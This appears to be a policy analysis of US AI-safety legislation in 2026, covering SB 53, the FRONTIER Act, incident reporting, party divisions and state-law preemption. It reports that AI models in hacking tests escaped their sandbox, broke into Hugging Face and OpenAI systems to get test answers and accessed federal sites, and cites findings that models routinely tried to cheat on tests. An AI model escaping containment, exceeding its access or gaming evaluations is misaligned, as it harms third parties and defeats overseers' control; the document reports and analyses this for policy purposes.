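Outsiders can compare published frameworks, but they cannot see the incident reports and internal risk summaries that developers send the state. Companies file these through a confidential channel run by Cal OES, the governor's emergency services office, and the law exempts the filings from public records requests, under the text posted on the legal site Counsel Stack. At a hearing on August 10, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

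At the same hearing, a deputy director of the emergency services office testified that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers' amendments had limited several categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm," and the break-in physically hurt nobody. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon after OpenAI did, and those also fell outside the law.

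California has therefore pursued OpenAI under older, more general laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that his office was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law. On November 16 he sued, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. As of early December, the state appears not to have sought a penalty from any company under SB 53.

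California's complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court accepts these figures, the public had been told of about a third of the incidents that a government could find out about using its legal powers. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singled it out over a problem every major lab has identified, and that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, including technical and independent reports.

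OpenAI set limits on the independent report. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, could examine only 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular behavior in May. Mission Local reported that they also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had investigated. They published useful findings but could not address Bonta's question of whether OpenAI ignored warnings.

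The lawsuit also supports the case for disclosure. Bonta argues that OpenAI's public assurances about safety were deceptive, a claim he could not make if the company had said nothing. A law that only punishes false statements therefore gives companies a reason to say less, unless another law requires disclosure.

### The Hugging Face break-in under three bills

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, describes how, during internal tests of hacking ability in July, several models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's. An unreleased OpenAI research model did most of this. The models were running with reduced safeguards because, as OpenAI's first account had explained, the company wanted to measure the most they could do.

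Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI took several more days to connect the attack to its own tests. It disclosed this publicly on July 21. Three days later, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for a fuller account, which OpenAI took another month to provide.

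Suppose the president had signed all three bills on January 1, 2026, and every agency had met its deadlines.

| Bill | Whom it would cover | What the company would owe over the break-in | Earliest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Systems Transparency Act | "Certain AI companies", presumably including OpenAI | No incident report in the published summaries; updated safety disclosures with the next new or substantially changed model | Not stated |
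| H.R. 8094 | OpenAI, because of its number of users | No incident report; a public description of its procedures for handling incidents | About April 1, 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | OpenAI, as a frontier developer | A confidential report to the Under Secretary within 72 hours | June 30, 2026 |

The Senate's AI Systems Transparency Act would require companies to disclose their measures against dangerous operation. They would have to update their disclosures for a new or substantially changed model, but apparently not after a disaster involving an existing one. One of the models in the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public. Under the bill, OpenAI could have left its disclosure for that model unchanged until it next changed the model substantially.

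H.R. 8094 would have come too late. Had it been in full force, it would still have been somewhat useful, because reporters could have compared OpenAI's published incident response procedures with what the company did in July.

Only the FRONTIER Act would have set a deadline for OpenAI to report. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives gives the Under Secretary 180 days to set up a reporting channel, so it would have opened on June 30, just before the attack. Developers would then have 72 hours to report, starting when they have enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred. If OpenAI made the connection on July 19, its report would have been due on July 22, a day after it told the public. For this attack, the bill might have given officials a few days' more notice at most.

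The bill could have mattered much more before the hack. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that OpenAI's agents had been outside its control for months by then. If so, a bill already in full force might have required a report in May or June, early enough for officials to ask whether the tests should continue. That depends on whether irregular behavior inside a company's own systems counts as "loss of control". The bill does not define the term, and OpenAI's lawyers would have had good reason to say such behavior did not count.

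The incidents in Bonta's complaint show how much money could depend on this definition. Of the more than 80 incidents, 27 were public, which leaves at least 54 that were not. If OpenAI had been required to report those 54 and had failed to do so for 30 days, the maximum penalty, at $1 million a day for each, would have been about $1.6 billion. Under the business-practices law that Bonta is using, he can ask for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. A judge would probably award far less than the maximum in either case, but a company deciding whether to report a doubtful incident would take the daily penalty more seriously.

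Officials would have learned more under the FRONTIER Act, but the public would have learned hardly anything. Bonta would have received the report without a subpoena if California had opted in, while Congress would have had to wait for its yearly summary. None of the three bills appears to require a developer to warn victims such as Hugging Face, which spent days not knowing whose software had attacked it.

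Some of the missing information could come from regular reports on models that companies use only internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes four categories: what the models can do, how the company uses them, what safeguards apply and who is responsible. It weighs the benefits and risks of disclosing each item, and suggests the results could inform both public system cards and private reports to governments. The FRONTIER Act's quarterly summaries of internal risk could include all four categories, but the bill requires only a summary of the company's own assessment. If a company had not thought to assess its test environment, it would have nothing to report about it.

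### The call for binding standards

On September 16, 2026, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's two party leaders. The signatories included Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. In addition to transparency, they wanted Congress to empower the government, "not AI companies," to set mandatory safety standards, and to require independent audits and evaluations of models before companies deploy them, even internally. They also wrote that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. In his complaint two months later, Bonta made a similar charge and gave figures.

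Public knowledge of the danger did not prevent OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. A few months earlier, METR had reported that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Any developer could have read METR's report and sealed its test environment more tightly, but no law required developers to do so.

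Defenders of disclosure reply that the laws are a beginning. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." The emergency services office said the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, told KQED that he still considered it strong. But he thinks Newsom was wrong to veto his stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a kill switch. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53. Fortune asked whether tougher rules would also protect the largest companies from smaller competitors.

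The letter also faces a practical objection, because there is no settled standard for the government to impose. Two competent assessors could reach opposite answers about whether a model is "safe enough", just as they could when weighing benefits against catastrophic risk under the FRONTIER Act. A bad standard could be worse than none if companies did only what it required and officials mistook compliance for safety.

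This objection is convincing for the largest risks but much weaker for ordinary precautions. After the break-in, OpenAI said it was building more isolated test environments, tightening restrictions on internet access and adding monitoring. A regulator could require those measures of anyone who tests a model's hacking ability with its safeguards turned off, without first deciding how much catastrophic risk society should accept. Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses already follow similar containment rules, even though scientists disagree about how likely a pandemic is.

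The letter's proposals do not quite cover this case. They include more evaluation before deployment, but the Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation. More testing under the same conditions would have created more chances to escape, so a useful standard would have to govern how companies test as well as how often. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary could write such a rule into the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, if courts agreed that those requirements bind companies.

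## Where do the two parties agree, and where do they divide?

Republicans and Democrats come closest to agreement on the FRONTIER Act's proposals to make large developers publish safety information, report incidents and hire outside auditors. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said in September that large developers and safety advocates both already supported disclosure and third-party audits, according to Saxena. He expected that part of the debate to move quickly. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, which often disagree about regulation, recently backed independent watchdogs that could assess how companies develop AI, according to WVIA's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*.

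The overlap has also led more than two dozen House members from both parties to form an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Its chairs are Don Beyer, who wrote H.R. 8094, Nathaniel Moran, who wrote the incident reporting bill, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat. They plan to help write AI bills and to quickly assess incidents when AI systems malfunction. A caucus can't pass a bill, but it gives sponsors a list of likely supporters.

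Disclosure appeals to both parties partly because it postpones the hardest decision, whether the government should judge which models are safe. Republicans who distrust regulators can vote for it because it gives no official that power, while Democrats who want such a regulator can treat it as a first step, because a standard-setting agency would need the same information.

Some of the agreement is only in wording, however. Trump and Trahan both favor outside audits, but the auditors in Trump's accord report to a company's board. Those in Trahan's bill would report on whether a company meets a legal duty, and the public would see a summary.

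### Who could stop a dangerous model?

On September 29, 2026, Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his AI Safety Board bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. The board, part of the Commerce Department, would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. According to *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (Bennett and Mollenkamp, 2026), Cruz said the bill would give the board and the department too much authority, and he preferred a role for "independent judges." His reported objections did not concern the incident-reporting requirement.

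Giving judges a role could mean requiring officials to get a judge's approval before blocking a model, or letting the developer appeal afterward. If a court took 30 days to decide, requiring prior approval would expose the public to a dangerous model for a month, while a later appeal would cost the maker of a safe model a month of sales. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency, but only if officials bring them evidence, so Cruz's approach would still need testing or reporting rules to supply it.

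The question also divides Republicans. On September 16, John Kennedy of Louisiana tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require any advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, with the company deciding when to use it. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected that the mandate was too open-ended and asked whether doctors would have to build kill switches into software that analyzes prescriptions, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy refused, saying another study could cause more delay.

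Better drafting could address much of Paul's objection. A threshold like the FRONTIER Act's 10^26 operations would exempt a small prescription program, but a hospital tool that runs on a frontier model would still stop working if the developer switched that model off.

Supporters and opponents of a blocking power can both cite the Commerce Department's June 12 order, which kept two Anthropic models offline until June 30, according to MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute*. Supporters can argue that a purpose-built law would have been less disruptive, while opponents can point out that the same department would hold the new power. In an August letter, a group of senators criticized the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" and warned that it gave customers more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models. They also wrote that the government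 could not be "passive" about models that hack on their own (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

### Who would enforce the rules, and could victims sue?

The dispute over which agency should enforce the rules does not follow party lines. Bipartisan pairs of sponsors have chosen the FTC, Commerce, the Energy Department and Homeland Security. Gold (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, and Sanders both want a new agency.

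Trust in the people who run the agencies matters as much as their expertise. A Democrat who votes to give Commerce power over frontier models would, for now, give it to Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lau and colleagues reported that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with his family influenced his decisions on chip exports. A Republican who trusts Lutnick has to consider that a Democrat could hold the office from 2029. Federal judges serve for life and don't answer to the president, which is a point in favor of Cruz's idea.

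Lawmakers also disagree about lawsuits. Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican, wants companies to be liable for AI agents they design recklessly, and Khanna's plan includes liability and criminal penalties. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general could sue developers. Warner told the Senate that Congress must deal with liability for AI agents but should get safety right first.

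Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause without requiring an official to decide in advance how safe a model must be. But it is weakest against the largest risks, because a disaster could cost far more than the company is worth, and a company that a smaller disaster would already bankrupt has little extra reason to prevent a larger one. Companies also object that juries could punish conduct no rule had prohibited.

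Trump says existing law is enough. After lunch with technology executives on September 29, he told reporters that "we automatically have regulation" through the Justice Department and the FBI, according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI*. Both agencies can investigate crimes committed with AI. They would have more trouble bringing a case over the break-in at Hugging Face, because the main federal hacking law punishes intentional access and no person appears to have told the models to attack.

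### Self-regulation and the race with China

When a reporter asked that day why the country should trust companies to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people." House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the accord's "layers of internal and external review" but did not commit to any legislation. Two weeks earlier, he had said AI companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to. Brian Schatz, the Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, argued that companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would put their share price first.

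Events that week supported both men. OpenAI canceled the release of its Astra 6.1 model the day before the lunch because it had failed the company's own safety tests, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*. So a company can hold back a model even when that hurts its business. But OpenAI had also just disclosed that its agents had accessed the websites of three federal agencies, which self-regulation had not prevented. OpenAI had also chosen the safety standard that the canceled model failed.

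Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, suggested a compromise. He told reporters that companies could work out which rules they could operate under, with some kind of certification modeled on international quality standards. The certification resembles the audits in the FRONTIER Act, though Tillis did not endorse that bill.

Republican leaders' main argument against stricter rules is competition with China. Johnson told Fox Business that Congress should not "hyper-regulate this, because we'll lose the race to China." Trump says the race will have only one winner, and Cruz considers it ideological as well as economic. On this view, every month a US company spends on compliance helps Chinese companies catch up in a technology with military uses.

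Critics answer that China regulates AI more strictly than the United States does. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* cites Chinese chatbots that switched off image recognition during national college entrance exams, and adds that China had still cut the US lead from a reported several years to months. The chatbot example is weak because losing one feature for a few days does developers little harm, but China's progress shows that strict rules and fast development can coexist.

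The argument about competition with China is strong against the pause Sanders wants, which would stop American developers and leave Chinese ones free to continue. It is weaker against requirements to publish a safety plan or report incidents within 72 hours, because neither delays a release. Warner's requirement of 45 days' government access before release is a harder case. If the US lead is only a few months, 45 days is a large part of it, though a developer could reduce the delay by running the government's tests alongside its own.

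Several lawmakers in both parties want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI but reject the argument that safety measures would get in the way. Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, said Congress could set guardrails on the most serious threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead." Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, plans a bill that would let American labs and universities work with Chinese counterparts on shared safety tests. Daniel Cochrane, then at the conservative Heritage Foundation, said in 2025 that the whole conservative movement wanted to beat China but had "different prescriptions for doing so," according to Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*.

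### Divisions inside the parties

Lawmakers' positions range from leaving companies alone to banning the most advanced systems, and the two parties overlap in the middle.

| Who | What they want from the law | When government could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Trump and Johnson (R) | No new rules soon; companies police themselves | Under existing powers only |
| Paul (R) | A study of superintelligence first | Undecided until after the study |
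| Cruz (R) | Rules for catastrophic risks | With a role for judges |
| Kennedy (R) | A kill switch in every advanced model | Never; the company decides |
| Obernolte (R) | Safety plans, incident reports and audits | In an imminent emergency |
| Hawley (R) | Government testing, and liability for harm | If the developer refuses testing |
| Trahan (D) | The FRONTIER Act with stronger verification | In an imminent emergency; officials could also order fixes |
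| Warner and Schatz (D) | Binding standards and early access for testers | Not spelled out, but the standards would be enforceable |
| Khanna (D) | Certification, liability and a new agency | Presumably until it certifies the model |
| Sanders (I) | A ban on superintelligence and a pause on the most powerful systems | Through approval of every release |

Trump has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax," and Johnson has largely deferred to him. But the administration's June order on frontier models met notable resistance inside the government, and Trump signed it in private without notice, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. The White House published a loose framework for legislation in March, but Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) reported that Republicans in Congress still differed over how AI affects children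 and voters.

Hawley distrusts both AI companies and the industry partners regulators usually work with. He opened an investigation into OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in and wrote in The Washington Post that testing models before release should be mandatory. He is also reluctant to support anything AI companies could call a victory, so a bill could lose his vote if it gets an industry endorsement that reassures Cruz.

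Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican, worries more about harm to ordinary users than about catastrophe. In 2025 she abandoned a compromise with Cruz on limiting state AI laws, saying it could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives," according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*. Her 2026 package, developed with White House officials, focuses on children, content creators, communities and censorship, according to *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). It would include the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act, which covers digital copies of people's voices and faces. Cruz reportedly doubted that such a large package could pass the Senate but was later reported to back it, according to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*.

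Jay Obernolte, a computer engineer, takes a narrower approach than either of them. He wants permanent duties for a few companies, which puts him closer to Trahan than to his party's Speaker.

Democrats agree that Congress should legislate but disagree on how far it should go. Trahan argued in June that if Congress failed to act, it would "give the power to set the rules to a couple of powerful private companies." That month, a House Democratic commission planning the party's AI policy opposed her draft with Obernolte. Labor and civil liberties groups also opposed it, and it had no backing from the leaders of either chamber. Much of the criticism was about its override of state laws. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat on the party's internal AI panel, told reporters that states would have to act until Congress could.

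Lieu is willing to work on bipartisan bills and wrote the AI Kill Switch Act with Moran. Many other Democrats preferred to wait until after the election, when they expected to have more control over the legislation.

Trahan has since moved toward the critics in her party. Her revised version would add disclosure and audit duties for companies whose AI does much of the work of developing its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Lau and colleagues reported that she might go ahead without him. The changes may win Democratic votes, but without Obernolte the bill would lack the sponsor who could persuade Republicans in the Senate and the White House.

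Sanders rejects the idea that better disclosure would be enough. In early December he told the Senate it was "insane to continue building" a technology that many experts say people cannot control, AP reported. His closest ally on this point is Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, who also called for restrictions at a Washington conference in September, calling the moment "a hinge in history," according to WSVN's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker in January, has asked for immediate action in line with industry leaders' calls to slow down, but has not endorsed a ban.

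### The Cruz–Klobuchar talks

In the summer of 2026, Cruz, Thune and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar tried to write a bill on catastrophic risk that could win votes from both parties. Thune and Klobuchar had written the 2023 bill that expired without a Senate vote. On July 30, Klobuchar said she and Thune would advance a new bill "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*).

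The talks looked most promising in the second week of September. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had just resigned, warning that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sources told Gold that the senators might introduce their bill the following week and that no other bill had a chance before 2027. Developers and advocacy groups were already commenting on an unpublished draft.

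The draft went beyond disclosure by proposing a "duty of care" for developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others, like the one doctors owe their patients. Suppose a developer's tests show that its model can help design a biological weapon. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could generally comply by reporting that result and applying whatever safeguards its own framework promised. Under a duty of care, it would have to take reasonable precautions even if it had promised none, and someone else would judge whether it had done enough.

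The negotiators were considering several ways to enforce the duty. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products, according to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Officials might also be able to block the release of an unsafe model, which the developer could challenge in federal court. The draft would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. The senators had not settled how much power to give officials, and Reuters, which supplied both accounts, could not determine what would count as "reasonable."

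The meaning of "reasonable" would decide how strong the law was. If it meant common industry practice, a careless industry would set a low standard. If it meant every affordable precaution, a developer could have to do far more than any competitor. Victims might also try to use the duty in negligence lawsuits, which depend on a duty of care, unless Congress barred them from doing so.

The negotiators wanted different things from the bill. Cruz described its subject as "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats." A law limited to those threats might not cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models. Thune wanted guardrails that would not slow American companies, and on September 12 he discussed a way forward with Klobuchar, according to The Korea Times' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*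 (2026).

Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's top Democrat, was not one of the three lead negotiators, but she could influence other Democrats' votes. She publicly raised concerns on September 9. Semafor's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) described the underlying dispute as being over how far the bill should go. Her October plan, which included federal standards and independent audits before release, suggests she wanted stronger rules than Cruz would accept.

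Disagreements with Anthropic also put a bill on hold when the senators were close to proposing it, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close*, which relayed a report by Punchbowl News. Anthropic wanted developers to have to disclose risks publicly, but it objected to giving Commerce an ongoing power to obtain injunctions, which are orders that forbid a company from doing something. It had good reason to worry about that power after the June shutdown of its models. The disclosure rule would also have been the easiest for it to meet, because it already publishes safety reports. This account is secondhand and comes from unnamed sources, and it's unclear how much the disagreement contributed to the later standstill.

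Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stopped by September 29. Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the election, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz said he was frustrated and explained, "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill." The senators had no agreed text to put to a vote, though more time might have helped.

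Trump had also reduced the incentive to compromise. On September 14 he said existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign new rules. Republican senators would have had to defend a difficult vote on a bill Trump might veto. Cruz said on September 29 that he was still working with Thune and Klobuchar, and in November he told reporters he hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

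### What the AI companies asked for

Semafor reported that AI companies lobbied Congress harder for a federal law after Trump signed his June order. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Johnson, Jeffries, Sanders and Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, to promote the company's latest plan, which included mandatory model reviews. OpenAI called its approach "reverse federalism," meaning that Congress should build on state laws such as Illinois's instead of replacing them with something weaker. In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, urged Congress to put "meaningful action over policy perfection" before it adjourned.

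Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models. It also opposed blocking state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). Lau, Frame and Lennett reported in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory third-party testing in response to Trump's voluntary scheme.

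In September Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all called for slower AI development. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, so a joint slowdown may be illegal. AI companies therefore asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The administration called the request "moat-digging" (in business, a moat is anything that keeps competitors out), according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

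The suspicion is reasonable for an agreement to slow down, since the leading companies could use it to preserve their lead. It is less convincing for the FRONTIER Act, whose heaviest duties apply only to the richest developers.

Within the industry, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg have also dissented, playing down the danger of runaway AI and emphasizing each company's responsibility for its own products. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every major developer, so a slowdown would directly hurt its business. Huang also advises Trump, who has adopted a similar position.

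### Campaign money and public opinion

AI companies and their investors also spent money on the midterm elections, on both sides of the regulation debate. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise unlimited sums but can't coordinate its spending with candidates), said it raised $125 million in 2025. The group favors a single light national framework over separate state rules, and its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Both figures predate the main campaign season, so they don't show how much each side had spent by November.

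OpenAI asked Congress for a federal law that built on strong state rules, while its president, Brockman, funded Leading the Future, a group that wants to limit such rules. His donations were personal, but a lawmaker could fairly ask which position OpenAI would back if a bill came close to passing.

Advocates of a pause have started spending too. In early December, a group called Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier AI development. The amount is a small fraction of what Leading the Future reported.

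The public favors more caution than Congress has shown. AP reported that 64% of Americans in a September AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing "too fast," but it didn't give the sample size or the full question. It also reported overwhelming support for making human control of AI a government priority. The question about speed measures unease rather than support for any bill, since someone worried about jobs could give the same answer as someone worried about cyberattacks.

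In a November exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. Because the wording combines the two subjects, someone angry about a data center raising local electricity bills would count alongside someone who wanted safety audits, so the poll doesn't show how many voters care about disclosure.

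## Why is overriding state law the hardest point to settle?

Negotiators can compromise on most parts of a disclosure bill, such as a revenue threshold or a reporting deadline. Preemption is harder because California, New York and Illinois already have their own laws, and Congress must decide whether to override them. Since 2025, Republicans have tried to override state AI laws through a budget bill, a defense bill, an executive order and a White House plan for legislation, but none of these efforts has produced a statute that does so.

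### A floor or a ceiling

The federal minimum wage is a floor. Employers must pay at least $7.25 an hour, and states can require more, as about 30 do. The federal rule on nutrition labels is both a floor and a ceiling, because a state generally can't require a panel that differs from the federal one, even if its own would tell shoppers more.

Suppose Congress gave AI developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. If that were a floor, it would replace California's 15-day deadline, but Illinois could shorten its own to 48 hours. If it were a ceiling, the deadline would be 72 hours everywhere, and Illinois couldn't require more.

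A federal disclosure law could be a ceiling, which overrides stricter state laws, or a floor, which leaves them in place. Under a ceiling, a company accepts audits and published safety plans in return for one set of rules and protection from future state laws. Under a floor, it accepts the same duties but must still comply with each state's laws, so it has less reason to lobby for the bill. For the states' defenders, a ceiling means giving up laws they have already won, and the chance to pass better ones, in exchange for duties that a federal agency may or may not enforce.

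Obernolte and Trahan struck this bargain in their June draft, the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026) reports in *Congress Should Do Something* that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to sign on to a bill that preempted state AI laws. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking skills. Bullock called the result a true bipartisan compromise and said everyone hates it.

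Congress had already failed to make a similar trade on privacy. In July 2022, the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 53 to 2 for a national privacy bill that would have overridden most state privacy laws. California Democrats, including Speaker Nancy Pelosi, objected that it would weaken their state's protections, and the full House never voted on it.

### The attempts of 2025

The first attempt to override state AI laws offered their defenders almost nothing. In May 2025 the House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The ban exempted laws that treat AI like any other technology, but the bill set no federal safety rules to replace the state rules it blocked.

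Senate Republicans rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then negotiated a version that shortened the ban to five years and exempted some child safety laws. Blackburn later withdrew her support. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Only Thom Tillis voted to keep it.

Senators were less united than the margin suggests. Once the compromise had collapsed, the ban's supporters had little reason to vote to keep it, and Cruz himself voted to strike it. Still, the vote showed that Republicans who favored a national standard wouldn't fight for one without protections for children.

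House Republican leaders tried again that fall with the annual defense bill, and Trump publicly urged them to. In November, a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote to oppose the idea (McGuireWoods, *The Great American AI Act*, 2026). Some Republicans wanted to exempt state laws that protect children or prevent fraud, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Leaders gave up in early December without publishing a text or holding a vote.

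### The executive order and the White House framework

Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also denied states with "onerous" AI laws the federal broadband grant money left over after building networks.

A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. Only Congress can override one, or a court can find that it conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has repeatedly made this objection. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted"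 where it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the agency has no such authority.

The order also raised the argument that some state laws violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to disclose information. If a court accepted that argument, federal disclosure bills would be open to the same challenge, since the First Amendment binds Congress as well as the states.

The administration got some results without a court ruling. In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican's bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its AI Act in May with a weaker law based on notices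 to consumers, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. It is hard to tell how much the lawsuits mattered, because legislators had already postponed the original law once. Illinois enacted SB 315 despite the federal pressure on states.

In its National AI Legislative Framework of March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that "impose undue burdens," Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*. States would keep their general consumer and child protection laws, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI, but they could not regulate AI development, which the framework called "an inherently interstate phenomenon," according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. They also could not penalize developers when someone else uses a model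 to break the law.

The framework offered protections on children's safety, scams, energy costs and digital replicas of people's voices, and it opposed creating a new federal AI regulator. As Lennett described them, none of its main proposals would make a frontier developer publish a safety plan or report an incident, so the framework would have overridden SB 53 without replacing those requirements.

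Sen. Marsha Blackburn's own package, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, came out at about the same time and offered more. It would preempt state laws but also require developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm to users, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. Blackburn, who had sunk the moratorium, was willing to support preemption if it came with enough protection.

Democrats instead proposed the GUARDRAILS Act, which would cancel the December order. It would protect state laws from the president, but Congress could still override them with a later statute. The bill also had little chance of becoming law, since Trump could veto it.

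### The June draft's three-year freeze

Under the June draft, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. The draft defined development as what a developer does before deployment, including training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still regulate how people use AI, and their general laws, such as those on civil rights and product liability, would still apply.

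According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, replacing them with similar federal duties that state attorneys general could help enforce. It would simply preempt AB 2013, California's law on training data summaries, and part of SB 942, which requires large AI companies to watermark generated images, audio and video.

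The second group was a loss for some people because the draft's transparency reports wouldn't cover training data. An actor who wanted to know whether a model was trained on her films would have lost a weak state disclosure and received no federal one.

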